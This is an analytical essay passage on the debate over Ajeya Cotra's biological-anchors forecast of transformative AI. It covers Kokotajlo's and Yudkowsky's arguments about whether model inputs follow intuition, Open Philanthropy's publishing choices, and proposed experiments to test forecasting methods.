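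Kokotajlo said in the December thread that he had replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already think. The 20-year difference shows how much the result depends on the user. But because Cotra and Kokotajlo had to write their inputs down, other people can check some of them, which they couldn't do with a bare intuition.

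People who had worked at or with Open Philanthropy also replied to Yudkowsky. One said it had aimed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than its published estimates suggested. An engineer on Davidson's takeoff model said the basic model existed by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Open Philanthropy had not waited for short timelines to become respectable. Another participant noted that in 2020 Cotra had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters asked two years later expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. A forecaster who only wanted to sound respectable would probably have chosen a lower figure than Cotra's.

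One person's recollection partly supports Yudkowsky. They remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared encouraging others to build AI. If this is accurate, some people near the organisation were more cautious in public than in private, but it doesn't show that anyone adjusted Cotra's inputs.

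The best evidence would be saved versions of Cotra's spreadsheet, which could show whether she changed inputs after seeing the output and whether the changes moved the date towards 2050. Davidson has said that he sometimes constrained his inputs using his sense of a reasonable final probability, but nobody in these exchanges produced similar evidence about Cotra. Within about a year of Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 and Roodman's near certainty of explosive growth, which also counts against the idea that it wanted one respectable answer.

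Modellers could guard against the problem by publishing their inputs before they calculate anything, or by letting other people choose the inputs without seeing the result. Hadshar came close to this with the tournament's forecasts, but most of those were worse than Cotra's inputs, so removing the temptation to adjust inputs doesn't make them accurate.

### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about whether a model with rough inputs is better than unaided judgement, but the two sides compare the model with different people's judgement. Karnofsky compares Cotra's model with most people's feeling that transformative AI is nowhere near. By that standard he finds even Moravec's forecast of 2010 or 2020 impressive, since it could turn out to be much closer than "not for centuries". Yudkowsky compares the model with the views of someone who has thought about AI for decades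 and expects transformative AI sooner.

Researchers could test whether a model improves forecasts by giving it to one group of forecasters, giving another group only the same facts, and asking both to predict training costs, benchmark results and AI revenue over the next five years. Yudkowsky should welcome such a test, since he says that anyone who can really estimate the date of AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about nearer events. Cotra's forecasts have so far done well on spending and badly on algorithmic progress.

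Researchers could also test the biological comparison. For each task that AI already does as well as people, they could divide the computation the AI uses by an estimate of what the brain uses. If the ratio stayed within a factor of a hundred across many tasks, the brain would be a useful guide to how much computation the remaining tasks need. If it varied by a factor of ten billion, Yudkowsky would be right to ignore the brain.

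The two sides also disagree about whether one outcome can vindicate a method. The LessWrong critic thinks the matter is already clear, because Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better. That is premature while transformative AI has not arrived, and even its arrival would be weaker evidence than the critic suggests. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. If a rival method gave 50%, arrival by then would be five times as likely under the rival, so a reader who had trusted Cotra's model four times as much would come to slightly prefer the rival. If transformative AI didn't arrive by then, the evidence would favour Cotra's model by 90 to 50.

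Either result would be informative, but neither could show whether the losing method had a bad structure or one bad input. To find out, someone who agrees with Alexander could correct the rate of algorithmic progress now, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and publish its predictions for each of the next five years. They would also have to define what counts as a new paradigm. If they had to keep correcting the model to match events, its structure would deserve much less trust.

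The last disagreement is about whether publishing a number misleads people. Alexander remarked in 2022 that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, although it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Karnofsky replies that the organisation never promoted it as authoritative. It announced the report as a draft for comment and left it as a set of Google documents.

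A former market analyst described a different approach in the LessWrong discussion. When his employer asked him to forecast sales of carbon fibre for cars ten years ahead, he found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He persuaded his employer to publish a report without a forecast. The report explained the omission and described how the market might develop and how to respond in each case.

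Not publishing a calculation would have stopped anyone from quoting 2050 as though it were a finding. But without a calculation, it would have been much harder to see that the date depended heavily on algorithmic progress, or to work out what a better estimate would change. Publishing the calculation without a headline date would keep most of the calculation's benefit.

An experiment could test whether caveats make readers rely more on a forecast's headline date, as Yudkowsky believes. Researchers could give some readers only Cotra's median of 2050, others the full report with its warnings, and others the calculation without a headline date, then ask them all for their own probabilities and how they would spend a research budget. Yudkowsky would be right if readers of the full report clustered most tightly around 2050, while the warnings would have worked if those readers gave wider ranges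 and identified the weakest inputs.
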